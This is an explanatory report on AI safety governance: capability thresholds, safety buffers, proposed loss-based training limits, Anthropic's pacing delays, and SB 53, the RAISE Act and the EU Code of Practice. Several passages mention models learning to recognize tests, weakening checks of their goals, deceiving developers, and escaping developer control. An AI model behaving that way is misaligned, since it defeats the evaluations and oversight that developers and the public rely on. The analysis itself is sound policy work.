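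Besides using tests as an alarm, companies use them as evidence that a model lacks an ability, which they need to justify releasing it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, points out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI defend releases partly by citing upper bounds on the risk, and argues that the tests that could supply these bounds are running out. A saturated test can't set an upper bound, so the post suggests using problems that nobody has solved yet. A low score on a novelty benchmark is also an unreliable upper bound, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored either 13% or 95% on the same public games, depending on the harness.

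### A threshold in practice

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how slowly a trigger can work. Anthropic defines the threshold as crossed when a model makes overall AI capabilities progress twice as fast as they did from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed an earlier version of this threshold, and that doing so required judgments "more subjective than we would like."

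Anthropic's statements changed quickly in the fall, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. According to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic: We May Imminently Cross Our Own Red Line* (2026), the October 26 prospectus did not suggest that the threshold was near. In a new version on November 2, Anthropic said that it might "imminently" meet the threshold and admitted that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only after it occurred. On November 10, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold.

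Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the assessment covered only that model, while the decision concerned the company's direction.

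Basing the decision on expected models helps give advance warning. But METR dates the start of Anthropic's faster progress to October 2025, more than a year before the announcement. AI was probably not the only cause at first, so Anthropic may have crossed the threshold much later. Even so, the company had access to all its own data and declared the threshold met only 15 days after a prospectus that gave no hint it was near.

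The consequences of crossing the threshold are less clear. Version 2.2 of the policy required Anthropic to produce an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite from February 2026, introduced regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called flexibility the rewrite's fundamental design principle and complained that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on. A later revision clarified that Anthropic may pause development even when the policy doesn't require it. A flexible policy lets a company respond to a danger that nobody listed, but it also lets the company do little when a pause would be expensive.

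### Safety buffers

Tests happen only at intervals, so a company that waits for a test to show a dangerous ability may find it months late. The usual remedy is a safety buffer, which sets the alarm below the dangerous level to leave room for progress before the next test. Google DeepMind calls this lower level an "alert threshold" in its framework.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which was meant to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm achieves the same result with half the computing power, the same computing power counts as twice as much effective compute.

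Suppose a company tests every six months, and its effective compute grows tenfold a year. A model that falls just below the alarm level in January would not be tested again until July.

| Growth in effective compute | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Time to use up a sixfold buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times a year | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 9.3 months |
| 100 times a year (twice as fast) | 3.2 times | 10 times | 4.7 months |
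| 1,000 times a year (three times as fast) | 5.6 times | 32 times | 3.1 months |

At the original pace, the company's July model is within the buffer. If the pace doubles in January, the July model passes the dangerous level before anyone tests it. Testing every three months would have caught the speedup in April.

The buffer also has to cover the time the company takes to respond. If testing takes a month and new safeguards take another three, the buffer has to cover ten months of growth. In that time, effective compute would grow 6.8-fold at the ordinary pace, slightly more than the buffer allows, and 46-fold at twice that pace.

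Anthropic could not make its buffer work as planned. Its review of the first year came out in October 2024, about two months before OpenAI announced o3. The review found that the tests in one field had not been designed around the sixfold figure, because Anthropic's methods couldn't predict capabilities confidently enough. The company relied on observation and rough predictions instead, and considered the risk minimal while capabilities rose fairly smoothly with scale.

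The same review found that one round of tests finished three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Better tests help, since a poor setup can hide an ability. But on ARC-AGI-3, scores with the best available harness rose from 5% to near the maximum in 56 days.

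A company can avoid the problem with testing on a fixed schedule by testing whenever effective compute has grown by a set factor, and Anthropic's early policy included such a rule. This works only if capability grows with compute, which it may not do when a new method arrives. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation of its assessment that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

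Buffers are hard to set in biology. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which concerns novel weapons, but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. His doubt is reasonable. Nobody can safely carry out a real attack as a test, so developers rely on substitutes, and questions about a weapon that has never existed have no known correct answers to grade against. The results describe only the model tested, and nobody knows how much higher a dangerous successor would score.

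### Limits on development

Several proposals from 2026 would use measurements to slow development, as well as to decide on safeguards. When Jakub Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses in November, he proposed "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

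*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal, in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once loss enters a window of about 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know what they will be, and thinks developers may not be testing for them today. He also expects models to get better at recognizing tests, and current methods of checking their goals to work less well.

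At the pace METR estimated for 2026, OpenAI's loss would fall through that window in about seven weeks, so a model finished two months after its predecessor could skip it. A limit would therefore have to be set some way above the window, as another safety buffer.

Davidmanheim objects that loss per token is not comparable between companies, because Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 210. If one divides it into 300 tokens and the other into 350, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.60, and a limit of 0.65 would stop only the second. Measuring loss per character of a shared text would remove this problem. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily assemble such a text.

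A more serious problem is that loss covers only the first stage of training. Kaplan replied to Pachocki that a complete system of limits would have to correct for three drawbacks of loss. According to Lorica, Anthropic warned that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also spend the time finding better ways to train.

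A loss limit of 0.90 would have allowed OpenAI's o3 and blocked its GPT-4.5, although o3 was the more capable model. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that further training could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit.

Larsen and colleagues also worry about "overhang". If researchers keep improving their algorithms while a limit prevents them from using the improvements, those improvements accumulate. Someone could steal them, or a company could use them all at once when the limit ends, causing a capability jump that the limit itself made possible. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because a temporary delay gives more time and the industry could improve a first standard later. They would strongly prefer a version that also restrained the search for new algorithms.

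An alternative is to track the three measures that Anthropic proposed in September and give outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. This is harder to game than a single number, and the evaluators might notice a danger that no metric covers. But it is less definite than a numerical limit, because the three measures can conflict and leave room for argument about whether a company must stop.

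Another approach is to slow AI progress whether or not anyone has seen a warning. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable. The main problem is deciding what counts toward the limit. Counting everything a company does would be simplest, but it would leave no extra room for safety research. Their narrower definition exempts some safety and product work, and they would rather count harmless work by mistake than leave capability research uncounted. The limit would do less to stop a new idea that needs only small experiments, since these use little computing power.

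### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to an account by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. No incident prompted the delay, which was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing AI development enough to navigate it safely, but called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable."

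Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Going by Amodei's explanation, a benchmark alarm did not prompt this pause either.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the AI Futures Project's model, however, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because research continues during the delay. When pretraining starts in January, it can use whatever Anthropic's researchers have learned since November.

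Six more weeks before the model's weights exist may help someone trying to secure them, even if the wider race slows by only two or three days. A delay that short is of almost no use to a government that wants time to pass a law.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland expects this to matter more if the company keeps it up throughout a takeoff. In Lifland's model, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei suggested that a law could require a wait of 60 to 90 days. That would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months in the same model. Those figures are generous, since they are for a wait that begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement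 to a model. All of the estimates have wide ranges.

A required waiting period guarantees some days between the arrival of a model and one of its most important effects, faster AI research, even if nobody yet knows that the model is unusual. But METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, so a fourteen-day wait could end just as the first outside result came in. A wait that covers only capabilities research also wouldn't prevent an accident during training or testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

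Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown. Because America's lead over China is far shorter than that, he thinks it would probably also take an international agreement. He wants an immediate pause in AI research while governments negotiate. On his view, a warning a few weeks before a dangerous model arrives would come far too late for the main problem, though it may be useful for filters and security.

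EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a separate policy on the speed of development, because rules against deploying dangerous models may not be enough.

### What the laws require

Three sets of rules deal directly with the most capable models: two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and the EU's Code of Practice. The code is voluntary, but signing it is a recognized way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code.

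| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Published July 2025; the European Commission gained power to enforce the underlying rules on August 2, 2026 |
| Internal use | Large developers assess catastrophic risks from it and send the state summaries, normally every three months | Largely follows SB 53 | Risk assessment covers a model's whole life, but the duties concern models for the EU market |
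| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Testing | Developers publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new frontier model; the law sets no particular test | Largely follows SB 53 | Developers test for specified risks, usually with independent evaluators as well |

None of these rules refers to novelty benchmarks. SB 53 makes a company follow its own published framework, so if the framework has no trigger for a sudden rise in ability, the law doesn't supply one. The EU code comes closer to requiring advance warning, because companies that sign it must estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk category than any they have built.

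SB 53's reports on internal use cover the risk that a model can do harm before release, but they go to the state's emergency office and are not public. A quarterly schedule could also miss a fast rise. If an office had received one summary in early July and the next in early October, the first could have described models that scored under 2% on ARC-AGI-3 and the second a model that had nearly mastered it.

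Incident reports come after harm has begun, and their deadlines run from discovery. OpenAI told Australia's government about the Medicare breach about 26 days after noticing it. A 15-day limit would have shortened that delay by about 11 days, but would not have affected the 58 days before OpenAI noticed the breach. SB 53 probably would not have required a report. Its definition of a critical safety incident centers on death, injury, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

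The state laws also define frontier models by computing power, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The EU's threshold is a tenth of that. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations, but SB 53 may still cover some of them because it counts later training as well as pretraining. If better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, a fixed threshold will miss more and more of the models that matter.

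Amodei's proposed federal law would fill several of these gaps. Companies would have to assess risks every time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block either step if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lifland supports this power but expects disputed judgment calls because the science of risk assessment is so poor. Amodei wants federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) strongly agrees, and argues that companies should also remain liable for harm they cause, although liability alone would not be enough.

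### Preparing without a warning

Some preparations help whether or not anyone predicts a jump in AI capability. A hospital with tested backups can recover from an attack by a criminal, a hostile state or an AI agent. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call this kind of societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. Resilience does not depend on choosing the right benchmark, harness or threshold, so the argument for it gets stronger the less one trusts the warnings.

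Cryptography is a good example. In August 2024, the US standards agency published its first encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers, more than two years before Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their models had found weaknesses in older methods. An organization that began switching in 2024 because of quantum computers was already protecting itself against an AI discovery that nobody had predicted. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching years from now, which suggests that people easily put off such work without a warning.

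Resilience costs money before anyone knows which danger will arrive, and no city can prepare for everything. Backups and vaccines also do little about an AI system that its own developer can't control. Companies need ways to detect and stop such a system from inside, and these need to be working before training begins.

Preparation also makes short warnings more useful. Two weeks' notice is little help to a company that still needs six weeks to build a misuse filter, but it is plenty of time for one that has already built and tested the filter and decided who may switch it on.
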